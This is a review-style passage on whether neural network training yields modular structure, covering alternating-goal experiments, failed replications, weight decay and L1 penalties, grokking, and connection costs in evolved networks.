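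They applied this test to recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks and focused on two that share no computation. In networks with a softplus nonlinearity, separate sets of units already scored 0.59. In networks with a tanh nonlinearity, sets of units chosen by how active they were in each task scored 0.00, and a learned permutation scored only 0.08. A rotation raised the score to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. An ordinary ablation study would have found no modules in the tanh networks.

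Image models showed the same progression. Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style, then found each image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the Swin Base model, when the matrix was a permutation, neighbours in the style subspace were 1.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general map. In language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, syntax and meaning also separated far better under rotations and general maps than under permutations.

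The evidence from image and language models is weaker than the evidence from recurrent networks. Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, but the network might still use them together. Saha and colleagues suggest removing a subspace and testing the model's behaviour as a next step. A more flexible map is also more likely to find a separation, although they report control experiments indicating that the maps reveal structure already present. The recurrent result is limited too, because it comes from two tasks with nothing in common, where a clean split was most likely.

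Subspaces may be good enough for fast switching, since the network with the sum and the difference needs no more weight changes than the modular one.

### Overlapping neurons in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

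For every neuron in the models' feedforward layers, they estimated how much it contributes to the right answer:

attribution = (activity on original − activity on altered version) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the original answer changes as the neuron's activity rises. This technique, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of swapping in the neuron's activity from the altered problem without a separate test for each neuron.

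Han and colleagues then compared the lists of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each pair of tasks. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If the two lists are equally long, they share about 23 per cent and 6 per cent of their neurons respectively, whereas random lists would share 0.1 per cent. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would predict, but even tasks in the same domain have mostly different lists.

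The ablations showed a sharper contrast. Overwriting one task's top neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 per cent on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 per cent. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4 per cent within the domain and less than 0.5 per cent outside it. The contrast was much smaller for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 per cent within the domain and 2.0 per cent outside it.

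One weakness of the overlap measure is that a neuron with the same activity on both versions of a problem gets an attribution of zero, however essential it is. The measure might therefore miss a neuron that signals that the problem is an addition. Overwriting such a neuron with its activity from the altered problem would also change nothing. But Han and colleagues report similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their average activity, so this limitation cannot explain the whole contrast in the ablations.

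The overlaps might also reflect shared vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. As a check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to solve the problems, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

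These language models show more reuse than the small networks of Csordás and colleagues. For example, they relied on some of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words. One likely reason is that a language model uses the same inputs and outputs for every task, and the small networks shared weights when their tasks did too. But tasks in different domains also use the same inputs and outputs and overlap much less, so this can't be the whole explanation. Two tasks can also share a neuron without sharing the weights that do the computation.

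### When the overlaps appear

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter language model from scratch and ran the same attribution method after every early training step. They listed the top 1 per cent of neurons for each of 14 tasks and measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of one task's list that also appears on the other's. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Han and colleagues.

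Before training, when the weights were still random, two closely related grammar tasks already shared 15.3 per cent of their neurons. Both tasks require a noun to agree with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. Randomly chosen lists of neurons would share 1 per cent, and the baseline that Li and Li measured from similar pairs of tasks was 4.2 per cent. An untrained network has no learned functions, so this overlap must come from the wording of the tasks and the network's architecture. Overlap alone is therefore poor evidence of a learned module. The same effect also helps explain how GPT-2 can separate language from the other domains without being able to reason.

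Training then increased the overlap in two jumps, at about step 18 and at step 80. After the second jump, the two tasks shared more than half their neurons. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. The overlap rose only for language tasks, the one domain in which the model was improving. The physical reasoning tasks overlapped with each other about as much as with tasks from other domains, apart from a brief rise in one pair.

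Membership of the shared group kept changing. In one run, 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 neurons joined and left at least three times. The analysis covers only about the first 165 steps, and the standard training run for this model has 143,000. It shows how the overlaps begin, but the final groups could be quite different.

### The case for fracture

Kumar and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt that ordinary training produces useful modules. They think the main problem is that networks learn the same function several times, which many signs of modularity don't rule out. A network with one adder for a + b and another for c + d looks perfectly specialised in an ablation test, but teaching it a better way to add a and b doesn't improve how it adds c and d. They make the same point about a model that uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus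 and another for arithmetic in physics.

The results of Han and colleagues are open to this reading too. Low overlap between domains could mean that the model keeps different functions apart, or that it has learned the same function twice because both domains need it. Physical reasoning and arithmetic, for example, both involve comparing quantities. The overlap figures alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

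Both skull networks draw a nearly symmetrical skull. The network that people bred builds this symmetry into its early layers, so both sides of the skull come from the same computation. The network trained by SGD has the same architecture, but its units show no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. It draws the two sides separately and makes them match at the end. Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of disorder in two other pictures and in networks with a more standard nonlinearity.

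Kumar and colleagues looked at individual units, and a rotation might reveal tidy features, as it did for Saha and colleagues. They tried one alternative set of axes, based on the directions in which activity varies most, and still found disorder. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on any choice of axes. The bred skull continued to change in meaningful ways, while the SGD skull became distorted. This test is especially relevant to retraining, because gradient descent changes the weights. Saha and colleagues tested whether activity can be separated, which does not guarantee that small changes to the weights have orderly effects.

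The evidence for fracture in language models is much weaker. GPT-3 (2020) correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single mechanism would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number, and nobody can tell which happened from the answers alone. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear in larger models, but reply that a network can produce a perfect image of a skull and still be fractured. That is true, so only examining the inside of the larger models could settle the matter.

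They also limit their claim to SGD on a fixed network with a single objective. The skull network was trained to draw only one picture, so its training didn't reward reusable parts. A language model is trained to predict many kinds of text, which may do more to encourage parts that are shared among them.

### What the measures support together

Ordinary training leaves networks with more modular structure than chance would produce. This structure is faint in the connections but clearer when researchers remove neurons or subspaces, which often harms one kind of task much more than another. The evidence that networks reuse functions is weaker. Small networks often failed to reuse a function even when the experimenters made it easy, and in large language models the parts used for different tasks overlap only partly.

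For fast switching, the lack of reuse is the more serious gap. Separate parts can protect old skills while a network learns something new, but they give it nothing to build on. The modules in large language models are also very broad. If a new goal changed only one step of a calculation, a module for formal reasoning would help little unless the module contained smaller parts that could change separately. None of these measures counts the training steps a network needs after its goal changes, so a high score on any of them does not show that the network can switch tasks quickly.

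## Does training on alternating, related goals produce modules?

Training on a single goal does not reward parts that could be reused for another. Training on modularly varying goals might, because the goal changes from time to time but is always built from the same subtasks. If the parts that handle those subtasks survive each change, they may develop into modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) tested this idea with simulated evolution in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They wanted to explain why living things are so modular when simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs.

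### The retina experiment

Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks whose input was a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible pictures. Each half of the retina, left and right, has its own fixed list of patterns, and it contains an object if its four pixels match any pattern on that list. One goal was to report whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one did.

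Suppose half of the 16 patterns on each side count as objects. The two goals then require different answers for the 128 pictures with exactly one object, so a network that answers perfectly for one goal gets half the pictures wrong when the goal changes.

Changing just one number can correct all those answers. Suppose one module outputs 1 if it detects an object on the left and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the right. A final unit adds the two signals and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. The sum is 2 with two objects, 1 with one object and 0 with none. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 therefore switches the unit from computing "and" to computing "or" without changing either detector.

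The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 600 networks, divided among separate "islands". In each generation, the networks that answered best left more offspring, with random changes. Every ten generations, the algorithm copied the 50 best networks from each island to the others, where they replaced networks that had been eliminated.

To score modularity, Kashtan and Alon adjusted the measure Q for what chance would produce:

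Qₘ = (Q − Q_random) / (Q_max − Q_random)

Q_random is the average Q for random networks, and Q_max is the highest Q a comparable network could reach. A network no more modular than chance scores 0, and the most modular one possible scores 1.

Networks that evolved towards a fixed goal were not modular. Those that evolved under alternating goals had one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the modules' signals. Only the final part had to change when the goal changed.

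A second experiment, on logic circuits, gave the same pattern. The two goals were "(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)" and the same expression with OR in place of AND. XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In typical results from *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), evolution under a fixed goal produced a compact, entangled circuit of 10 gates. When the goal changed every 20 generations, evolution produced a circuit of 11 gates, with one module for each XOR and a third for the final AND or OR. After each change, mutations that rewired the circuit for the new goal spread quickly through the population.

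Circuits that started from scratch also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when goals alternated than when the goal was fixed, and the speedup was larger for harder goals. If T is the time a goal takes when it is fixed, the speedup was roughly proportional to T⁰·⁷, so a goal that takes 100 times as long gets a speedup about 25 times as large. This speedup doesn't measure how quickly a network that has already learned one goal can switch to another.

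*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) describes two controls in this work. A population that started out modular quickly lost its modules under a fixed goal. When the goals varied at random, without common subtasks, modules did not form and the speedup was smaller. It therefore appears that the goals need to share subtasks as well as change.

### A replication that failed

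In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat the neural-network experiment and found entangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals. The networks were still entangled after the team changed the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selecting parents.

The team used a simpler rule than the original study for choosing which networks reproduce, and did not attempt the logic circuits. It argued that these differences should not matter if alternating goals are a general cause of modularity. The team still called the replication "mostly" failed, and planned a more exact one, for which Kashtan was willing to share his code. Since the team also used evolution, its result doesn't show what gradient descent would do.

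*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also found no increase in modularity under any combination of settings. It simulates gene networks as hosts evolve against parasites, and the pattern of gene activity that evolution favours keeps alternating. The researchers thought modularity might not have increased because the whole pattern alternated, leaving no stable part to form a module, but the result was the same when they let only half the genes take part. An earlier model by other researchers had produced modules, but it presented its two targets together instead of in turn and represented genes and disturbances differently.

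### Goals that never repeat

In the retina task, repeating one switch could easily favour a network tuned to that switch, as the team suspected had happened. For example, the last hidden layer could have one unit that turns on when there are objects on both sides, and another that turns on when there is at least one object. Neither unit is specific to a side, but their outputs add up to 2 for two objects, 1 for one object and 0 for none, as in the modular network. The final unit can use the same thresholds as it does there, so switching between "and" and "or" takes no more changes.

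The modular network can switch to a new goal, such as "left but not right", by changing the weight on the right-hand signal from 1 to −1 and using a threshold of 0.5. In the other network, a single object on the left produces the same activity in the last layer as a single object on the right. Changing the final unit therefore can't separate the two cases, and earlier layers have to change too.

As a remedy, the team proposed drawing goals at random so that none recurs, a method it called "randomly sampled modularly varying goals". It had not tried this, and recognised that training might not settle on any solution if the goal kept changing abruptly.

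The choice of goals matters as well as their number. Adding "exactly one object" to the retina goals would not help produce modules, because this goal also treats the two sides alike. The network with the entangled last layer could compute it by subtracting one unit's output from the other's.

### A model that follows the slope

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reduced the problem to a case they could solve exactly, and in doing so moved it close to gradient descent. Their system is a table of weights A, which turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. It is modular if the inputs and outputs fall into groups and each group of outputs depends only on its own inputs. A goal consists of a few inputs, the columns of V, and the outputs required for them, the columns of U. Written as a loss, the quantity that evolution reduces is

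L = ‖AV − U‖² + ε‖A‖²

The first term measures the errors and the second is a small penalty on squared weights. The weights change at a rate proportional to the slope, so this simplified evolution is gradient descent with weight decay.

In the smallest example, goal 1 is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The modular solution passes each input straight to its own output. If the first output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, the goals require

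goal 1: a₁ + a₂ = 1
goal 2: a₁ − a₂ = 1

Under goal 1 alone, any point on the first line is a perfect solution. The penalty selects (½, ½), where the squared weights add up to ½, over the modular point (1, 0), where they add up to 1, so the output mixes both inputs.

If the goal changes to goal 2, gradient descent moves the weights from (½, ½) directly towards (1, 0), where the two lines cross. When goal 1 returns, the weights already satisfy it, so the network no longer has to change, apart from small movements caused by the penalty.

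Alternation also makes convergence faster. Under a fixed goal with ε = 0.01, the weights move towards the line about 200 times as fast as they move along it. When the goals alternate rapidly, the loss is in effect the average of the two, which for these weights is

(a₁ − 1)² + a₂² + ε(a₁² + a₂²)

This bowl is equally steep in every direction, so there is no slow direction left. But under a fixed goal, the weights quickly reach the line, where the network already performs the goal, and the slow movement that follows only makes the weights smaller. The model therefore does not show that alternation helps a network learn a goal sooner, although Kashtan and colleagues expect a larger benefit in realistic problems, where a search can get stuck.

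Once the goals stop alternating, the penalty slowly moves the weights from (1, 0) back to (½, ½), and the modularity disappears. The same happens in larger versions of the model. Any modules that alternation produces in this way last only while the goals keep alternating.

The result also depends on the goals sharing a solution. With three inputs and two examples per goal, the weights that fit both examples perfectly for a given output form a line in three-dimensional space. Two random lines in that space almost never meet. When Kashtan and colleagues alternated between such goals, the weights settled near the place where the lines came closest, and the network did badly on both goals. When random goals happened to share a non-modular solution, training found it quickly. So in this model, alternating between goals produces modules only if the solution they share is modular.

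No single set of weights can solve both "left and right" and "left or right", because the two goals require opposite answers for pictures with one object. If the goals alternated very rapidly under gradient descent with a squared-error loss, the best compromise would be to answer one half for each of those pictures. The network therefore needs time to adapt after each switch. Kashtan and colleagues found a similar need for time with goals whose modular solutions differed slightly. The weights first became modular and then moved between the two solutions, but they adapted fully only if each goal lasted long enough.

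The model has no hidden layers, so once the goals determine which function it computes, they also determine its weights. This makes modules too easy to find. A deeper network can compute a fully separable function and still mix the signals inside it. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) trained networks with three hidden layers to compute four functions, each of a different input. Ordinary gradient descent found non-modular solutions, although the task didn't require the four signals to mix. To produce modules in such a network, alternating goals have to affect how it computes the function as well as which function it computes.

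### The two-digit trial

A reader of the AI Safety Camp posts tried random goals with gradient descent on the digit task, using networks whose second-to-last layer had only two units. One group of networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training pictures) on the fixed goal x + y. The other group trained on ax + by, where a and b were nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8, chosen at random every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, a and b were both 1, so both groups finished on the same goal.

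This schedule is close to the team's remedy. With 256 possible pairs of coefficients, nine random draws have about an 87 per cent chance of all being different.

To measure modularity, the reader replaced the digit in one half of the picture and kept the other half fixed. In a modular network, the units for the unchanged half should not react. If v and w are the lists of activities before and after the replacement, the score is

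|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

which is the size of the change relative to the typical size of the activity. Lower scores should mean more modularity. The average was about 0.68 for the fixed goal, over four runs, and about 0.55 for varying goals, over roughly four runs. The spread between runs was around 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, so the drop of about a fifth is probably not just chance.

It's less clear that the drop reflects modules. Suppose two units have activities (1, 0) before the replacement and (0, 1) after it, which gives a score of 1.41. If both activities were always higher by 1, they would be (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the score would fall to 0.63 even though the network's parts were no more separate. Varying goals could have lowered the score in this way, for instance by making some units active whatever the picture shows.

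The score can also be the same whether each unit represents one digit or a mix of both. For the pictures "7 and 2" and "3 and 2", it is 0.78 whether the last two units hold the two digits or their sum and difference, because switching between these only rotates and stretches the activities.

The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure but had found nothing better. Once or twice, the networks with varying goals failed to learn to predict anything, and the average of 0.55 excludes those runs. The team had feared this problem, though a different step size might have prevented it, since the targets can be eight times as large as for x + y. The trial did not measure how quickly either group learned a new pair of coefficients. It is the most direct test of random goals under gradient descent described here, but it was informal and had only a handful of runs.

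### Image classifiers and forgetting

A network that learns a new goal often loses its ability on the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen and Murata (2020), in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, tested whether alternating between goals reduces it. They used SGD to train convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. The goal alternated between recognising aeroplanes and recognising ships in the same photographs. These goals have no explicit subtasks in common, but both presumably benefit from detecting edges and curves.

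After 600 epochs of alternating training, the networks got back to 96.5 per cent accuracy on aeroplanes within a few epochs. A network that had trained only on ships took longer. Since nine in ten photographs show no aeroplane, a network that always answered no would score 90 per cent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternation on structure, because the alternating networks were trained on aeroplanes for half of their training and the ship network was never trained to recognise them. We would expect the alternating networks to have some advantage even if both kinds of network were equally entangled.

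Chen and Murata cycled through up to ten categories, keeping each goal for between 1 and 100 epochs. Relearning was fastest with few goals and frequent changes. With more than six goals and 100 epochs per goal, the networks relearned aeroplanes more slowly than the ship network learned them. Long training on other goals apparently erased whatever alternation had preserved. With only a few goals, however, the networks reached higher accuracy when each goal lasted longer.

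Chen and Murata counted small patterns of connections rather than measuring modularity directly. One such pattern is the bifan, in which two units both connect to the same two units in the next layer. After the weakest connections were removed, bifans were more common in networks trained on alternating goals than in those trained on one goal. But a network can have more bifans and be less modular. The eight-unit example in the previous section has 2 bifans and a Q of 0.39, while the fully connected version has 36 bifans and a Q of 0. Chen and Murata compared their counts with those in randomised networks, which controls for the number of connections, but a densely connected group of four units can still have strong links to the rest of the network.

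*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020), by the same researchers, is unusual in measuring both modularity and how quickly a network learns new goals after gradient descent on alternating ones. This time the network alternated every epoch between aeroplanes and trucks. To calculate Q, the researchers treated each channel (a group of units that applies the same filter across the image) as one point in a graph, and left out the fully connected layers.

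| Network | Q |
|---|---|
| Untrained, average of ten | 0.142 |
| Trained on aeroplanes only | 0.187 |
| Trained on aeroplanes and trucks in turn | 0.204 |

Training on a fixed goal therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the total rise in Q, and alternating between goals accounts for the rest. Each of the two scores after training comes from a single network.

The researchers then trained both networks on goals that neither had seen, for 50 epochs each. The alternating network learned to recognise ships and cats faster than the fixed-goal network, with a larger lead on cats. The researchers suggest that the fixed-goal network also learned ships quickly because they are so similar to aeroplanes. They also compared the weights before and after learning, and concluded that the alternating network's connections changed less within modules than between them, as one would expect if it was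 reusing the modules.

But the researchers also repeatedly multiplied the alternating-goal network's filter weights by 0.99, a form of weight decay that the fixed-goal network did not receive. A control network with this weight decay and a fixed goal had modularity between that of the other two, so alternation seems to have had some effect of its own on Q.

The experiment doesn't show whether the higher Q made learning faster. The alternating network had learned to recognise two kinds of object and the other only one, so it may have acquired a wider range of visual features, which would help with cats whether or not the network was modular. A fairer comparison would train another network on both categories at the same time, with one output for each, and then select networks with equal accuracy but different Q. No published experiment seems to alternate goals under gradient descent and separate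 the effects of modularity and experience in this way.

The gain was also smaller than in the evolved circuits, which could return to a perfect solution for a familiar goal within a few steps. The image network trained on alternating goals, by contrast, stayed less accurate than the one trained on aeroplanes alone. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of real photographs.

### Recovery before a document returns

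Language models show a different effect of repetition. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) continued training Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 100 documents, one after another. It went through them five times in the same order.

On the first pass, the loss on a document fell while the model trained on it and then rose as the model moved on to others, which is ordinary forgetting. On later passes, the loss on a document began to fall again while the model was still training on the documents before it. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery. They found it for all 100 documents, but only in models with enough capacity.

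When a document returns, the model therefore starts from a lower loss than if it had kept forgetting, which should reduce the training needed to switch back to it. This is limited evidence about switching goals, because the model was predicting text throughout and only the documents changed. The experiment also did not test for modules, and the model could recover without them. If training on one document is always followed by training on the next, gradient descent could reach weights from which a step that helps with the first also helps with the second. This adjustment would help only while the order stayed the same, much as tuning a network to a single switch between "and" and "or" would help only with that switch.

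## Does weight decay encourage modules?

In the linear model of Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, weight decay slowly undid modules once the goals stopped alternating. Others have argued that weight decay should encourage modules, because it weakens connections and a module has only weak connections to the rest of the network. Weight decay has several separate effects, so it can work against modules in some networks and encourage them in others.

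### Three effects that follow from the update rule

The three effects below are derivations for simplified networks, not experimental findings.

Unused connections fade. With learning rate η (the step size) and decay strength λ, each step of gradient descent changes a weight to

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, the last term is zero and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.9999. The weight falls to half its size after about 6,900 steps and to 1 per cent after about 46,000, but never reaches zero. In the digit network, any useless connections between the two recognisers would fade this way, making the network's structure more modular. But the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay of every connection that matters to the output. If one layer mixes two signals and the next layer separates them again, weight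 decay can't simply remove the mixing, because both layers are in use.

Sharing a feature costs less than copying it. Suppose a hidden unit supplies a feature of the input through an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, both positive, so that the feature reaches the output with strength uv. If a task needs strength a, then v = a/u and the sum of squared weights is

u² + a²/u²

This is lowest when u² = a, where it equals 2a. Two tasks with a separate unit each therefore cost at least 4a. If they share one unit, there is a single incoming weight and two outgoing weights of a/u, so the cost is

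u² + 2a²/u²

Setting the slope to zero gives u⁴ = 2a², so u² = √2·a and the penalty is 2√2·a, or about 2.83a. Sharing therefore lowers the penalty by 29 per cent from the 4a for two separate units. For n tasks, the penalty is 2na with separate units and 2√n·a with a shared unit, so with 100 tasks sharing lowers it by 90 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both tasks compute the feature from the same inputs. In the study by Csordás and colleagues, the two sums had different inputs, so a shared adder would have needed extra weights to route the numbers, which could cancel the saving.

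Weight decay shrinks circuits that serve only one goal while the network trains on another. With the same settings as before, their weights fall to 37 per cent of their original size after 10,000 steps on the other goal, but only to 99 per cent after 100 steps. A signal that passes through two such weights in a row falls to 14 per cent of its strength after 10,000 steps, because the two reductions multiply. A circuit that both goals use keeps its strength, since training on either goal maintains it. Weight decay therefore puts goal-specific circuits at a disadvantage when goals change slowly, but makes almost no difference when they change quickly. This assumes that the unused circuit doesn't affect the current goal's loss. In practice it often would, and gradient descent might overwrite the circuit long before it faded.

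Together, these effects can favour reuse rather than separate modules. If two tasks need the same features, the network with the lowest penalty uses the same units for both instead of a separate module for each. Shared features could help with fast switching if the new goal also needs them. But a network can share all its hidden units between tasks and still have no parts that can change independently.

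Weight decay also doesn't concentrate a shared feature in a single unit. Suppose we replace the shared unit with two identical units, each with all of the original's weights divided by √2. Each new unit supplies half the feature's strength to each task, and the sum of squared weights is still 2.83a. So although weight decay discourages separate copies of a feature for separate tasks, it doesn't discourage duplicates that each serve every task.

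### How a penalty on absolute weights differs

An L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values can set weights to exactly zero. At each step of gradient descent, it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, ηλ, however small the weight is. With the settings above, an unused weight of 0.5 reaches zero after 5,000 steps.

An L1 penalty can remove weights that are slightly useful. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½(w − w*)², where w* is its best value, and λ = 0.1. Weight decay, which here adds ½λw² to the loss, leaves the weight at w*/1.1. An L1 penalty, which adds λ|w|, leaves it at w* − 0.1, or at zero if w* is between 0 and 0.1. When w* is 1, the results are almost the same (0.91 and 0.90). When w* is 0.05, weight decay leaves the weight at 0.045, but the L1 penalty sets it to zero. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi,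 Ouyang and Qian, 2026) explains that weight decay doesn't remove such weights because the slope of w² is zero at w = 0, so even a small gradient from the loss keeps a weight away from zero.

L1 penalties also discourage duplicates. Splitting the shared unit into two identical ones raises the sum of absolute weights by 41 per cent. L1 can also penalise mixing signals. To pass two digits through two linear units, a network can give each digit its own unit, using four weights of 1, or it can have the units carry the sum and the difference of the digits, using eight weights of magnitude about 0.71. The squared weights add up to 4 either way, but the absolute weights add up to 4 in the first network and 5.66 in the second.

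This advantage doesn't always hold. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, the modular weights (1, 0) and the mixed weights (½, ½) both add up to 1, so an L1 penalty would not favor the modular solution.

### The claim that regularisation causes modularity

In a 2021 forum post marked as exploratory, the writer claimed that common regularisers, including L1 and L2 penalties and dropout, make networks more modular, and that modularity makes them generalise better. For the first claim, the writer argued that nearly all of a network's parameters are connection weights, so penalising parameters penalises connections. The writer also cited experiments with simulated evolution and the clusterability study by Filan and colleagues.

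The clusterability study gives this little support, because its L1 and L2 penalties had erratic effects on clustering. The second step also treats two kinds of success as one. The evolutionary experiments measured how quickly networks adapted after the goal changed, while regularisers are normally used to improve accuracy on new examples of the same task. A regulariser could improve that accuracy without creating any modules.

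One commenter thought dropout worked very differently from L1 and L2 penalties, but wondered whether it was just another way to penalise connections. The writer thought it might be, but pointed out that units could respond to dropout by forming more connections, so that losing any one input would matter less. Another reader asked why highly specialised parts would make a network less modular. The writer replied that without dropout, training can add connections between specialised parts that improve performance slightly and blur the boundaries between them. Nobody in the discussion ran an experiment, although later work is relevant to the question about dropout.

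### Removing memorised answers

Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, starts to answer new ones correctly. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* by training a network on 1,200 strings of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. At first the network used all thirty digits to memorise the answers. The penalty on weights then gradually shrank the connections from the 27 irrelevant digits, and accuracy on new strings rose sharply when the last of these connections faded.

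This goes further than the fading of unused weights, because the memorising weights did help with the training examples. The training loss rose slightly before the network generalised, as training traded some accuracy for smaller weights. But this demonstration used an L1 penalty. Pearce and colleagues note that the more usual L2 penalty produces many small weights and redundant units on the same task, as the calculation about duplicates would suggest.

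They also trained a network of 24 units with ordinary weight decay to add two numbers modulo 67. After it generalised, its units fell into groups, and the activations in each group rose and fell with the inputs at a particular frequency. Each group calculated a wave that depended on the sum of the two numbers, and adding these waves gave the highest value at the right answer.

These groups are recognisable sub-circuits, but they all do versions of the same calculation. Pearce and colleagues explain that using several frequencies let the network lower its loss without larger weights. So weight decay seems to have encouraged several parallel circuits for one function instead of one module for each subtask. The network kept memorising when decay was too weak and learned nothing when it was too strong. Its task never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing memorised answers would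 help a network switch tasks faster.

### Low rank is not the same as modular

Weight decay also tends to produce weight matrices of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can pass on a signal. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, studied networks with a single output at points where the pull of the penalty exactly balances the slope of the loss:

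λθ = −∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights. They proved that in a deep network without nonlinearities, every weight matrix before the output has rank one at such a point. They also proved a looser bound for networks with rectified units. This bound applies to an average over the layers and allows fewer strong directions as λ increases.

A low-rank matrix need not be modular. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next with the same weight, the matrix has rank one and no modules. Two modules that carry independent signals need a matrix of rank at least two. If the low-rank tendency reduced the matrix to rank one, it would therefore make such modules impossible.

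It can help to keep tasks apart when their inputs are already different. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori considered two networks trained separately with weight decay, where the inputs for one task are nearly perpendicular to the inputs for the other. Adding the two networks' weights together gives one network that performs both tasks about as well as the originals. For an input x from the first task, the change in the output after training for a time t is at most

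f′₀(x) · e^(−λt) + a term that shrinks as the inputs become more perpendicular

where f′₀(x) is the output of the second network before training. The first term shows the effect of fading. The second network starts with random weights that respond to the first task's inputs, but its own training never uses them, so weight decay clears them away. They proved this for linear models and some simple networks, and found the same behaviour in experiments with deeper ones.

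The merged network has something like functional modules, in the form of separate subspaces for the two tasks. But the division comes from differences between the tasks' inputs, and the researchers combined the halves themselves. The method would not separate "left and right" from "left or right" in the retina task, because both goals use the same pictures.

### Weight decay in modern training

Arguments about which network has the smallest weights may also miss the main reason that weight decay helps in practice. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that reached the same training loss and the same total squared weight. The classifiers that started with a large learning rate were more accurate on new pictures, and the size of the final weights couldn't explain the difference.

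They argue that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from approaching zero. The gradients from different batches then continue to differ, and this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. They found no regularising effect in language models that see most of their data only once. In these models, weight decay acted like a change in the learning rate, which lowered the training loss, and it also made training at low numerical precision more stable.

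This doesn't rule out an effect on modules, which D'Angelo and colleagues did not measure. Unused weights still shrink, and with one of their settings for image classifiers (a learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.01) they would reach 1 per cent of their original size after about 4,600 steps. But whether sharing a unit between tasks reduces the penalty depends on the architecture. Some networks rescale each unit's output to a fixed size, so the incoming weights can shrink without weakening the feature. Almost all of the penalty then comes from the outgoing weights, which add a² for each task whether or not the tasks share a unit, so the 29 per cent reduction disappears.

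### Connection costs in evolved networks

The best evidence that penalizing connections leads to both modules and faster switching comes from simulated evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks on the eight-pixel retina task for 25,000 generations, with the goal fixed at "left and right". In one group of 50 trials, they selected networks only for performance. In the other, they also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. Performance mattered more, because connection cost counted in selection only a quarter of the time.

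| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Generations to switch from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues ran the switching tests only on networks that already performed perfectly on the old goal, so differences in performance on that goal can't explain the results. The networks had also evolved under just one goal before the switch, so they couldn't have adapted to repeated switching, as networks under alternating goals might.

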